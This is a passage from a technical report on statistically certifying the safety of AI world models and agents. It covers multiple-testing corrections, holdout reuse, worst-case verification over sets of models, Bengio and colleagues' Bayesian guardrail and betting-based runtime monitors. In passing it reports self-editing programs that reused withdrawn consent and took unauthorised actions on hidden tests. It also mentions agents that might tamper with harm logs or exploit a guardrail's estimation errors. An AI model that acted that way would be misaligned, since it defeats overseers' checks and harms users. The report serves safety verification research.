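Adding a good candidate does not solve the problem. If 999 candidates have an error rate of 0.002 and one has an error rate of 0.0001, the good one passes 74% of the time, but about 77% of all passes still come from the other 999. Every survivor has the same record of 3,000 successes, so the developer cannot use the test results to choose among them.

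### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. Let δ be the probability of a false certificate that the developer accepts for the whole search, n the number of trials per candidate and b the bound on the certificate. A candidate with a true rate above b passes with probability at most (1 − b)^n. The probability that any such candidate passes is at most K times that. Setting K(1 − b)^n equal to δ gives

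b = 1 − (δ/K)^(1/n) ≈ ln(K/δ)/n.

For K = 1,000 candidates, δ = 0.05 and n = 3,000, the bound is 0.0033, which is 3.3 times the bound for a single candidate. This ratio is 1 + ln K / ln(1/δ), so it grows only with the logarithm of K.

| Candidates | Bound after 3,000 clean trials | Inflation factor | Clean trials needed for a bound of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 1 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 0.0018 | 1.8 | 5,300 |
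| 100 | 0.0025 | 2.5 | 7,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.0033 | 3.3 | 9,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0056 | 5.6 | 16,800 |

The candidates do not have to be independent, so the developer can test all of them on the same 3,000 recorded trials. But K must include every candidate that could have received the certificate, even those the developer abandoned.

As with a single candidate, this does not limit the share of issued certificates that are false.

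### Why the usual correction makes passing easier

Applying Bonferroni's method to false rejections, as statisticians usually do, would be a mistake here because it would let wrong models pass more easily. The tank's discrepancy test, whose null hypothesis is that the model is correct, would reject about 50 of 1,000 correct models at the 5% level. To keep the chance of rejecting even one of them below 5%, the usual correction lowers α to 0.00005, which raises the limit from 1.96 to 4.06 standard errors. A model with a true discrepancy of 3 standard errors would then pass 85% of the time instead of 15%.

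This correction suits a developer who mainly wants to avoid discarding a correct model. But a false certificate comes from passing a wrong model, and the chance of doing so at least once also rises with K. To control that chance, the developer should assume each candidate is unacceptable and pass it only if the data are strong evidence otherwise. The zero-failure test already works this way, because 3,000 successes are strong evidence against any failure rate well above 0.001.

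*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) sets up its test in the same direction for AI agents that revise their own prompts, tools and workflows. The null hypothesis is that a proposed revision performs worse than the current version by at least a stated tolerance. The agent adopts the revision only if the test rejects that hypothesis.

### The false coverage rate

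Bonferroni's method limits the probability of even one false certificate among all the candidates. A developer who certifies many models at once might instead accept a small share of false certificates. The false coverage proportion is the number of false bounds divided by the number of bounds reported, or zero if the developer reports none. The false coverage rate is the average of this proportion over repetitions of the whole procedure.

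In the example with 1,000 candidates at a rate of 0.002, every uncorrected certificate is false. The false coverage proportion is 1 whenever any candidate passes, so the false coverage rate is 92%.

Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2024), in *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals*, give a simple way to limit this rate to δ. If the developer selects s of the K candidates, each selected candidate gets a confidence interval with error level δs/K. For the zero-failure test, the bound becomes ln(K/(δs))/n. With 1,000 candidates and 3,000 trials, the bound is 0.0018 if 100 survive, 0.0029 if three survive and 0.0033 if only one does. The bound for a single survivor is the same as the Bonferroni bound, so the method offers no improvement over Bonferroni to a developer who certifies only one model.

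The developer also cannot certify 100 models at 0.0018 and then deploy only the one with the smallest ε. About five of the 100 bounds might be false, and picking the smallest ε could favour those models. For a claim about the deployed model alone, s is 1.

The method requires intervals based on e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose average is at most 1 if a given hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, a value of 20 or more has a probability of at most 5%, since otherwise the average would exceed 1.

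For example, suppose a gambler bets £1 that a candidate will succeed in all n trials, at odds that would be fair if its failure rate were p. The gambler loses everything if the candidate fails once and otherwise ends with 1/(1 − p)^n pounds. If the rate is p, the average payout is £1, so the payout is an e-value. After 3,000 successes, the e-value against a rate of 0.002 is 406. The confidence interval at error level a contains every rate whose e-value is below 1/a. With no failures, its upper end is 1 − a^(1/n), the same as the ordinary zero-failure bound, so using e-values doesn't widen the interval in this case.

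A short argument shows why the selection rule does not matter. Let E be a candidate's e-value at its true failure rate. Its interval is false only if E is at least 1/a, so the count of false intervals for that candidate, 0 or 1, is never more than aE. With a = δs/K, the false coverage proportion is therefore at most

(1/s) × (δs/K) × (sum of E over the selected candidates) ≤ (δ/K) × (sum of E over all K candidates).

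The number selected, s, cancels. Each E has an expected value of at most 1, so the right-hand side has an expected value of at most δ, no matter how the developer chose the survivors or how the candidates' data are related.

An older method by Benjamini and Yekutieli uses ordinary confidence intervals at the same error level, δs/K, if the data are independent and the selection rule meets certain conditions. Without these assumptions, it divides the level by about ln K. With three survivors out of 1,000, the bound would then be 0.0036, which is worse than Bonferroni's. Xu and colleagues prefer the false coverage rate to coverage conditional on selection partly because conditional methods require analysts to state a selection rule in advance and follow it. The drawback is that a false coverage rate of 5% may be an average over searches that mostly certify nothing.

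*Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) extends the approach from one number to a whole distribution, such as the response times of an AI model on a phone. For each promising configuration that developers choose, by any method, it gives upper and lower limits on the probability that the response time falls below any given value. The false coverage rate stays below δ even if the developers chose the configurations using the same data.

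For n measurements per configuration, the limits lie √(ln(2/q)/(2n)) above and below the observed share. Without selection, q equals δ. After selection, q is smaller because the method converts ordinary p-values into e-values at level δs/K. Farzaneh and Simeone compare this with splitting the data. By their formula, with 1,000 configurations and δ = 0.05, a developer who selects 500 gets tighter limits by using all the data unless the split reserves at least 51% of it for estimation. If the developer selects only one, a split gives tighter limits even when it reserves as little as 26%. Splitting is therefore usually better when only one model will be deployed.

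### Testing again after a repair

The calculations so far assume that the developer knows K and has all the candidates before testing starts. In practice, engineers often test a model, repair what went wrong and test again. They do not know how many rounds they will need, and each new candidate depends on earlier results.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this problem for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The target was 99% confidence that the software would fail on at most one demand in 1,000, which requires about 4,600 demands without a failure. After any failure, engineers had to remove the fault. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the test. Its supporters considered this conservative because it did not count the successes before the failure.

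Littlewood and Wright point out that judging software only by the test it finally passes ignores its earlier failures, which may be a sign of poor design or an incompetent team. If engineers kept repeating the test, software of any quality would eventually pass, even if nobody fixed any faults. Software that fails on one demand in 500 would need about 10,000 attempts on average to pass.

Their alternative counts all demands since testing began. After one failure, the total must reach 6,635 demands, so the length of the next test depends on when the failure happened.

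| First failure | Further demands required without a failure |
|---|---|
| On demand 1 | 6,634 |
| On demand 1,000 | 5,635 |
| On demand 2,033 | 4,602 |
| On demand 4,602 | 2,033 |

Two failures raise the required total to 8,402, and three raise it to 10,041. If repairs leave the failure rate at one in 500, the software has less than a one in 7,000 chance of ever passing.

Under this rule, a late failure still shortens the next test, which Littlewood and Wright consider undesirable for safety-critical software. They prefer the requirement discussed earlier, a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will succeed. Each failure then adds about 4,630 demands to the required total, so every test after a failure is longer than the original, even if the failure came on the last demand.

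Both rules assume that a repair does not change the failure rate. Littlewood and Wright argue for giving no credit for removing a fault, because the fault may have contributed almost nothing to the failure rate. They concede that the assumption is not conservative if a repair introduces a worse fault. This is a serious limitation for world models, where a repair might replace a whole component and make the earlier record almost irrelevant.

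When engineers repair a model after a failed test, they can treat each repaired version as a new candidate, test it on new data and divide δ over an unlimited number of rounds. For example, round j could have an error level of δ/(j(j + 1)). These levels add up to δ because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1. To certify a failure rate of at most 0.001 with δ = 0.05, the model needs about 3,700 clean trials in the first round, 7,700 in the tenth and 12,200 in the hundredth. The guarantee holds even though earlier failures influenced each repair, because each candidate is finished before its test data are collected.

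Recent work on self-improving AI uses the same kind of error budget. *SGM* (2025) describes a "statistical Gödel machine" that limits the probability of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement. In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider programs that propose several edited copies of themselves in each round. Their method divides each round's error level among the copies and keeps the sum over all rounds within the total budget. In six recorded runs in which a language model rewrote its own instructions, the method decided every round correctly after reading an average of 19.4% of the possible test scores. The guarantee concerns scores on a fixed set of tasks, so a safety case would also need an argument that those tasks represent what the program will meet in use.

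### Reusing the same test data

Collecting new data for every round may be too expensive, and engineers can easily test a repaired model on recorded trials. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove a limit on how much this reuse can raise the probability of a false pass. Suppose a test has probability at most β of passing any given unacceptable candidate that was fixed in advance. If engineers instead choose the candidate after seeing a report on the same data, and there were R possible reports, the probability of a false pass is at most R × β. This is Bonferroni's argument applied to all the candidates that the engineers might have chosen.

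The size of the correction therefore depends on how much engineers learn from each test report. If they learn only "pass" or "fail" and stop at the first pass, they reach the tenth candidate only after nine fails, so there is only one possible tenth candidate. For ten rounds on the same 3,000 trials, K is then 10 and the bound is 0.0018.

But engineers usually need to know what went wrong. If each report also identifies which of 1,000 scenarios caused the failure, three failed rounds could produce a billion sequences of reports. The bound for the fourth candidate is then about 0.0079. In general, each bit of information from the test data adds ln 2/n to the bound, or about 0.00023 here. If a learning algorithm uses the test data to produce a model that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound rises to about 0.2. For a neural network with millions of parameters, this argument gives no useful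 bound.

Dwork and colleagues use the idea in a method called SparseValidate, which lets analysts ask yes-or-no questions about a holdout set, data reserved for checking results. If most answers are as expected, the whole exchange has a short description. For example, 1,000 questions with at most two unexpected answers can produce only 500,501 sequences of answers, compared with 2^1000 without that limit. After such an exchange, the bound for the zero-failure test would be about 0.0054.

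Their other method, Thresholdout, compares a result on the training data with the same result on the holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the analyst receives the holdout result with random noise added. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single data point can affect what the analyst sees. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the training and holdout results don't disagree too often.

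These privacy-based guarantees are less useful for rare failures because they limit the absolute error of an estimate. One of them limits the probability of an error larger than τ to 3 × exp(−τ²n), so n would have to be about 4.1 million to estimate a failure rate to within 0.001 with 95% confidence. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), the amount of data needed also grows with the square root of the number of adaptive questions, and no computationally efficient method for arbitrary questions of this kind can do much better. For candidates fixed in advance, it grows only with the logarithm of their number.

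Gao and colleagues tested what happens when AI agents repeatedly reuse a pool of validation tasks. Under a simple rule that accepted any revision with a higher score, an average of 45.59% of accepted revisions were worse than the version they replaced. A new statistical method reduced this to 2.78% and produced higher final scores than other statistical methods.

Their method limits the "false evolution rate", the expected share of accepted revisions that are unacceptably worse. It also makes the test stricter when tasks have appeared in earlier rounds. But the developer has to choose how much stricter, and the guarantee holds only if this allowance is at least as large as the real bias from reusing tasks. The experiments are encouraging, but a developer making a safety case would have to justify the allowance for their own data.

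### A fresh sample for the final candidate

The easiest guarantee to defend comes from a certification sample that nobody uses until the search is over. Developers can build, test and repair models in any way they like, then choose one and test it on that sample. If the chosen model has no failures in 3,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.001, however many candidates came before it.

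In the example with one good candidate among 1,000, wrong candidates made up about 77% of passes on the first test. Running a second, independent test of 3,000 trials on every survivor would reduce that share to about 1%. The 1% figure is still not a guarantee about a particular certificate, because it depends on how many of the original candidates were good.

Engineers who cannot collect new trials can hold back half of those they have. With 3,000 trials, choosing a survivor on one half and certifying it on the other gives a bound of 0.0020, compared with 0.0033 if they use all the trials for both purposes. At δ = 0.05, an even split gives a smaller bound whenever there are more than 20 candidates. However, a good model may fail the final test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.0001 has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials. If the engineers then repair it or choose another,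 they need a fresh sample and a new share of the error budget.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fresh sample to certify AI systems that answer only when they appear reliable. Before drawing the sample, developers must fix how the system scores its own reliability, which groups of cases receive separate guarantees, and the order in which they will test possible cutoffs. The sample must also come from the conditions the certificate covers.

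Priye and colleagues calculated how many examples would give an 80% chance of certifying that a system's error rate is below 10%. If the true error rate is 5%, a single guarantee requires 179 examples. Each guarantee requires 287 examples when there are 5 simultaneous guarantees, 450 when there are 50, and 600 when there are 500. The margin between the true error rate and the target matters far more than the number of guarantees. With 50 guarantees, raising the true error rate from 5% to 9% increases the requirement from 450 examples to 13,407. Developers may therefore gain more from improving the final model than from reducing the number of candidates.

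### Programs that pass the public tests

A fresh sample helps only if it can reveal the relevant fault. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied this problem with language models that repeatedly edited small programs. In one task, the program had to get a simulated user's consent before acting, and the models had to reduce its running cost without breaking the consent rules. Asking for consent was expensive, so a program could save money by reusing earlier consent, even if the user had since withdrawn it.

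In one study, the selection rule kept the cheapest program that passed the public tests. For the first three rounds, these tests covered only four of eight categories of situation. By the third round, the selected programs cost 70.6% less to run than the originals, but only 15.3% of them avoided unauthorised actions on hidden tests covering all eight categories. When the public tests covered all eight categories from the start, every final program was correct across the four tasks, and the average saving was still 43.4%.

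Even the full public tests missed some faults. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the rules so that permission could depend on an approval elsewhere in the system. They added public tests for the change and selected programs using up-to-date results on these tests. After 60 edits, none of the 48 selected programs acted without authorisation on tests built from the original templates, but three did so on independently built tests with new combinations of events. In a longer run of 100 edits, none did so on the template-based tests and six did on the independent ones.

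More trials of the same kind would not have exposed these faults. The Bonferroni correction does not help either, because it assumes that an unacceptable candidate will probably fail a long enough test. If ten of 1,000 world models omit a hazard that never occurs on the test rig, a developer who chooses the survivor with the smallest ε may well choose one of those ten, because omitting a hazard tends to lower ε.

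## Verifying safety against every surviving model

Developers can keep every model that the data do not reject, rather than choose one, and have the verifier prove a bound that holds in all of them. If ten of 1,000 surviving models omit a hazard, the other 990 include it, so the proof will fail for a policy that cannot handle the hazard. The surviving models form a credal set, which Dalrymple and colleagues allow as a world model. The certified ε is the highest probability of harm under any model in the set.

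### Why a false certificate is unlikely

Let C be the set of surviving models. The engineers issue a certificate at threshold ε only if C is not empty and the probability of harm is at most ε under every model in C. Suppose their tests keep the true model in C with probability at least 1 − δ. The certificate is false if the real probability of harm exceeds ε. That cannot happen while the true model is in C, because the verifier has checked every member. Therefore

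P(false certificate) ≤ P(true model is not in C) ≤ δ.

The argument holds whatever the engineers do with C afterwards. They can use the best-fitting model in C to tune the controller, or try many policies until one passes verification under every model in C.

One way to build C is to test each candidate at false-alarm level δ and keep those that pass. Only one candidate is the true model, so the probability of rejecting it is at most δ however many candidates there are, and the engineers need no Bonferroni correction. A wrong model in C can only raise the certified ε, so the danger is that the test rejects the true model, and the engineers limit that probability by choosing δ. With a single survivor, the danger was that the test would pass a wrong model, and the miss rate β depended on an unknown error.

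This is still an error rate per test, not per certificate. If the test data are independent of what happens in deployment, the probability that the engineers issue a certificate and harm follows is at most ε + δ. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.05, this limit is about 5%, so a very small ε helps little unless δ is similarly small.

### Three models of a shut-off valve

Suppose the water tank has three shut-off valves of the same type, which stick independently. In an emergency, the tank overflows only if all three stick. Three candidate models put the probability that a valve sticks at 1%, 5% and 10%. The engineers close one valve 25 times on a rig, and it never sticks. They reject any model that gives this result a probability below 5%.

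| Valve sticks | Probability of 25 clean closings | Overflow per emergency | Probability of the model after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 10⁻⁶ | 69% |
| 5% | 28% | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 25% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 10⁻³ | 6.4% |

The last column assumes that the three models were equally likely before the test. All three survive the test. Engineers who choose the best fit report a risk of 10⁻⁶, while those who verify against every survivor report 10⁻³. Both groups use the same data, so the thousandfold difference comes entirely from the choice of model.

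An operator who sees only the lower figure does not learn that a valve ten times as likely to stick would have produced the same clean record in one test out of 14. The operator also does not learn that the average risk, weighted by the probabilities in the last column, is 9.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 95 times the reported figure. Two thirds of that average comes from the least probable model.

Engineers could also report an average over the set of models, weighting each model by its probability given the data. *Data-driven and Model-based Verification* (Haesaert, Van den Hof and Abate, 2015) calculates the confidence that a physical system meets a specification in this way. The average is less pessimistic than the worst case, but it depends more directly on the prior and requires the true system to be in the set.

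With more data, the worst case approaches the best fit. After 29 clean closings the engineers can reject the 10% model, and after 59 they can reject the 5% model, which leaves 10⁻⁶ as the worst case. If they set δ to 10⁻⁶ instead of 0.05, the permitted error probability is 50,000 times smaller, and they need 132 and 270 closings to reject the same two models, about 4.6 times as many.

### Simultaneous inference

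Statisticians use similar reasoning to protect confidence intervals against model selection. In regression, each possible choice of predictors is a submodel with its own coefficients, so ten predictors give 1,023 submodels and 5,120 coefficients. In *Valid post-selection inference*, Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013) widen all the confidence intervals by a common factor, so that with 95% probability every interval in every submodel is correct at once. Researchers can then choose a submodel by any method, including looking at plots or changing their minds, and its intervals will all be correct with at least 95% probability.

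Berk and colleagues call the main step a "significant triviality bound", because the largest error in the selected submodel cannot exceed the largest error across all submodels. Covering every submodel widens the interval only moderately when there are few predictors. If the error variance is known, an ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. With ten predictors, the wider interval extends 2.80 standard errors if the predictors are uncorrelated, and never more than 4.28. The width increases with the number of predictors p, at a rate between √(log p) and √p.

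*Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues, 2018) proves that no less demanding method gives the same protection. The proof considers a selection rule that picks a submodel with an incorrect interval whenever there is one, so the reported intervals are correct only if the intervals for every submodel are correct. A developer who always picks the model with the smallest ε may come close to this rule without intending to. Kuchibhotla and colleagues also require researchers to fix the list of possible predictors before they see the data.

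The common objection that simultaneous methods can be too conservative has less force against a credal set. The objection, which *Selective randomization inference for subgroup effects with continuous biomarkers* (2025) repeats, is that these methods cover every model when only one needs it. Berk and colleagues' intervals describe the best approximation within each submodel, so they have to cover all the submodels but do not need any of them to be correct. A safety certificate is about the real world, so it needs one candidate model to be correct, and only that candidate has to survive testing.

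### A guardrail based on plausible theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies worst-case reasoning to an AI system that keeps learning as it operates. It proposes a guardrail that blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory of the world assigns that action too high a probability of harm. The paper compares the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the highest estimate of harm can never be lower than the correct one.

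Bengio and colleagues start with a prior probability for each theory and update it by Bayes' rule. If the observations are independent and come from the same distribution, the posterior probability of the true theory tends to 1. After enough observations, the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm will predict a probability of harm at least as high as the true one, so the guardrail can rely on it, but the theorem does not give the number of observations needed.

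Their main result does not need independent observations. Let P(i\*) be the prior of the true theory and W the reciprocal of its posterior. By Bayes' rule,

W = [sum over all theories j of P(j) × P_j(data)] / [P(i\*) × P_true(data)],

where P_j(data) is the probability of the data under theory j. A new observation z multiplies theory j's term in W by P_j(z)/P_true(z). Since z comes from the true theory, the average of this factor is

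sum over z of P_true(z) × P_j(z)/P_true(z) ≤ sum over z of P_j(z) = 1.

W therefore never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale, like the gambler's payout in the previous section. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. W starts at 1/P(i\*), so with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ × P(i\*). If the prior was 0.2 and δ is 0.05, the posterior stays at or above 0.01 forever with at least 95% probability.

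Bengio and colleagues rank theories by posterior probability and keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction c of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. (They call this fraction α, which in this report denotes the false-alarm level.) Any theory with a posterior of at least c stays, because the combined posterior cannot exceed 1. If c is less than δ × P(i\*), the true theory therefore remains in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the true probability of harm from any action is at most the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set.

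Nobody knows P(i\*), because nobody knows which theory is true. With 1,000 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, c must be below 0.00005. But if the true theory's prior were one in a billion, that cutoff would exclude it before any data arrived. Engineers can avoid this problem by comparing each theory's posterior with δ times its own prior. By the same supermartingale argument, the true theory then stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, for any nonzero prior. But a far-fetched theory leaves this set only when the data count against it, so the set may be enormous or even infinite, whereas Bengio and colleagues' set is always finite.

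Keeping several theories also helps when we cannot tell from the data which is right. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory that predicts actual harm and another that predicts what a log will record as harm. Both fit the data equally well while the log works. With a small enough cutoff, the set is very likely to contain both, so the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper with the log if the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

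### How pessimistic the worst case is

A bound over many models may be so high that it rules out useful actions. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which exploded if a reward exceeded a limit. The agent began with a uniform prior over 1,024 possible reward rules. With c close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With intermediate values, it behaved much like a guardrail based on the average risk. With c close to 1, explosions were frequent. A 95% guarantee in this setting requires c below about 0.00005, which is at the cautious end.

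Control engineers have reported smaller losses. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) studied systems with known dynamics and unknown random disturbances. In one task, a satellite had to reach another without hitting a third. The worst-case calculation guaranteed at least a 56% chance of success, and the satellite succeeded in 74% of simulations.

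Badings and colleagues also compared a set of models with a single estimated model, for a drone flying through turbulence. The single model predicted a higher success rate than the drone achieved in 10,000 simulated flights. The worst-case guarantee over the set held for every sample size they tried. It needed more data, but reached the required 75% with 3,200 samples of the disturbance.

Engineers can also use a pessimistic result to plan the next test, because they can see which model produced it. In the valve example, four more clean closings would be enough to reject the 10% model and lower the worst case from 10⁻³ to 1.25 × 10⁻⁴.

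### Interval models

Verifying every surviving model separately is impossible if there are infinitely many. Engineers can instead give each transition probability a lower and an upper limit. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, describe such an interval model as an uncountable set of ordinary models that differ only in their transition probabilities. They calculate the intervals from observed transitions and divide the permitted error probability δ among them, so that the true model lies inside all the intervals with probability at least 1 − δ. They then look for a policy that performs well even under the worst probabilities the intervals allow.

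The verifier can find the worst case without listing the models. Suppose that after an hour of normal operation the tank stays normal with probability 0.90 to 0.98, comes close to the brim with probability 0.01 to 0.08, and overflows with probability 0 to 0.002. The lower limits add up to 0.91. The verifier assigns the remaining 0.09 to the most dangerous outcomes first, adding 0.002 to overflow, then 0.07 to the brim and the last 0.018 to normal operation. The worst distribution is therefore 0.918 for normal operation, 0.08 for the brim and 0.002 for overflow. The verifier repeats this step backwards from the final hour to get the bound. The calculation allows the probabilities to change from hour to hour, so if the true probabilities are constant, it can only overstate the risk.

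This shortcut saves a lot of work. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the number of extreme distributions grows exponentially with the number of possible next states. The paper's formula gives about 3.9 million extreme distributions for a single action with 21 possible next states. Its methods avoid listing these distributions and handled models with up to 14.9 million transitions.

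Bahmani and colleagues also find that verification is harder if a transition's probability interval includes zero, at least for specifications that cover an unlimited time. The worst case may then remove the transition and change which states the system can reach, so the verifier has to solve a kind of game. If every possible transition has a lower limit above zero, much of the analysis is the same as for a single model.

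Model size remains a problem. Badings and colleagues divided the satellite's six-dimensional state space into 158,125 regions, and one version of the model had 560 million transitions, too many for a computer with 64 gigabytes of memory. They solved this by building a smaller model for each time step. For general theories of the world, Bengio and colleagues list calculating posteriors and finding a cautious theory as open problems. They expect to use neural networks for this, but then an agent might learn to exploit errors in the network's risk estimates. If the exact worst-case risk is too hard to compute, a verifier can safely use any figure that is provably higher, though the result will be more pessimistic.

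Engineers who update the intervals repeatedly also need to keep the total error probability within δ. Many methods collect data, verify the interval model and collect more data if the bound is too loose. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of these methods allowed an error probability of δ in every round, which invalidates their guarantees. If engineers recalculate a standard confidence interval after every observation, it will sooner or later exclude the true value. Kueffner and colleagues instead use intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, contain the true values at every step. Some of these intervals consist of every value that a continuing test has not yet rejected. Their software needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best method.

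### When the truth is outside the set

The δ argument fails if none of the candidates is correct. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. If the theories put the probability of heads at 60% and 40%, a surplus of ten heads favours the first by 58 to 1, and a surplus of ten tails favours the second by the same odds. A fair coin produces arbitrarily large surpluses both ways, so the posterior repeatedly swings from near certainty in one wrong theory to near certainty in the other.

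Testing each theory separately can reveal this problem, but posterior probabilities cannot, because they always add up to 1 and the most probable theory always stays in the set. If 1,000 tosses produce 500 heads, the engineers' tests will reject both theories, since each predicts a result more than six standard deviations away, and the surviving set will be empty. If the true model were among the candidates, this would happen with probability at most δ, so an empty set is strong evidence that the list is incomplete. The engineers should not issue a certificate until they have found what is missing.

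Interval models are less likely to exclude the truth, because the true probabilities only have to lie within the intervals. Suilen and colleagues propose intervals that widen again when new data contradict them, which helps if the environment changes, though their 1 − δ guarantee applies only to a simpler kind of interval. Both kinds require engineers to know which transitions are possible. Kueffner and colleagues point out that no finite sample can rule out a transition of arbitrarily small probability. If engineers know that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, then 3,000 observations of an action in a given state have a 95% chance of including any particular one. Without such a minimum, a model that leaves out every unobserved transition may omit the accident that the proof is about.

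Even if some models survive testing, the true model may not be among them. In the valve example, all three candidates assume that the valves stick independently. Suppose that silt in the water makes all three valves stick together 1% of the time. A model that includes this fault fits the 25 clean closings exactly as well as the best of the three candidates, but its overflow risk is 1%, ten times the worst case in the table. If the engineers add it to the set, they can no longer certify an overflow risk below 1%, and no number of tests on a single valve will change that. They would have to close all three valves together about 300 times without all of them sticking at once.

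## What a runtime monitor promises

A validation test ends before the system goes into use, so it cannot detect valves that start to stick at the same time a year later. A runtime monitor keeps testing the world model during operation and raises an alarm when observations are too inconsistent with it. The monitor is anytime-valid at the 5% level if the probability that it ever raises an alarm when the model is correct is at most 5%, however long it runs. An ordinary 5% test repeated after every observation does not have this property.

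*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that bet against the model. Its main example is an agent on a line of cells. At each step the agent tries to move left or right, and sometimes it slips the other way. The world model is an interval model in which every intended move succeeds with probability between 65% and 85%. It leaves out a wind blowing to the right, which makes moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left only 55%.

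### Fair bets

The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each step it places a bet by assigning a payoff to every possible outcome, and after the step it multiplies its wealth by the payoff for the outcome that occurred. A bet is fair if its average payoff is at most 1 under every distribution that the model allows.

For example, when the agent tries to move right, the monitor might choose a payoff of 1.1 for a success and 0.4 for a slip. Among the success rates that the model allows, 85% gives the highest average payoff:

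0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995.

This is below 1, so the bet is fair. The alarm sounds when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm level of 5%.

Because wealth multiplies from step to step, its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the payoff. With the wind blowing, this growth rate is

0.95 × ln 1.1 + 0.05 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045 per step.

The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so wealth reaches 20 after about 67 steps if the agent always tries to move right.

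### Why false alarms stay rare

By Ville's inequality, which also kept the true theory in Bengio and colleagues' set, the monitor's wealth ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α if the model is correct and every bet is fair. To see why, suppose the monitor stops betting once its wealth reaches 1/α. Its average wealth after n steps is still at most 1, because no fair bet can raise the average. Wealth is never negative, and it is at least 1/α in every run with an alarm by step n. Therefore

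P(alarm within n steps) × 1/α ≤ average wealth after n steps ≤ 1,

and the probability of an alarm within n steps is at most α. This limit is the same for every n, so it also covers a run of unlimited length.

The monitor can base each bet on everything it has observed so far, and engineers can check its wealth as often as they like. As with a fresh certification sample, post-selection bias does not raise the false-alarm level, provided that the monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets only on new data.

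The 5% limit applies to a single run. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that operate in separate episodes, with the monitor's wealth reset before each one. Over 100 independent episodes, the chance of at least one false alarm could exceed 99%. A Bonferroni correction keeps that chance at or below 5%, but wealth must then reach 2,000 instead of 20 to trigger an alarm. At a steady growth rate, that takes about 2.5 times as long.

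### Bets that miss a wrong model

Ville's inequality limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the monitor will detect a wrong model. For example, a monitor that always chooses a payoff of 1 never raises an alarm, true or false, because its wealth never changes.

A bet can also be too bold. Kurečka and colleagues consider a payoff of 1/0.85, or about 1.18, for a successful move to the right and 0 for a slip. With the wind blowing, the average payoff is 1.12, but the first slip reduces the monitor's wealth to zero. Its wealth reaches 20, the level that triggers an alarm, only after 19 successes in a row. This happens in 38% of runs, and in the other 62% the monitor never raises an alarm.

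The more moderate bet of 1.1 and 0.4 works well against this wind but not against a weaker one. If moves to the right succeeded at any rate between 85% and about 90.6%, the model would still be wrong, but the monitor's wealth would shrink towards zero. At 88%, for example, the growth rate would be −0.026. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives an example of the opposite mismatch, in which an event occurs 55% of the time but the monitor bets as though the rate were 80%. If the model puts the rate at 50%, the monitor typically loses about 14% of its wealth per step, even though the true rate is higher than the model's, as the monitor bet.

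Engineers do not know in advance how the model is wrong, so the monitor has to learn which bets to place. Kurečka and colleagues compared several ways to learn this on a line of 13 cells, where an agent tries to move left 90% of the time.

| Monitor | What it uses to choose bets | Average steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The true probabilities | 130 |
| Coordinate-based | The agent's position and the model's predictions | 350 |
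| Score-based | How likely the model considered each outcome | 1,200 |
| Transition-wise | A separate estimate for every cell and action | 2,100 |

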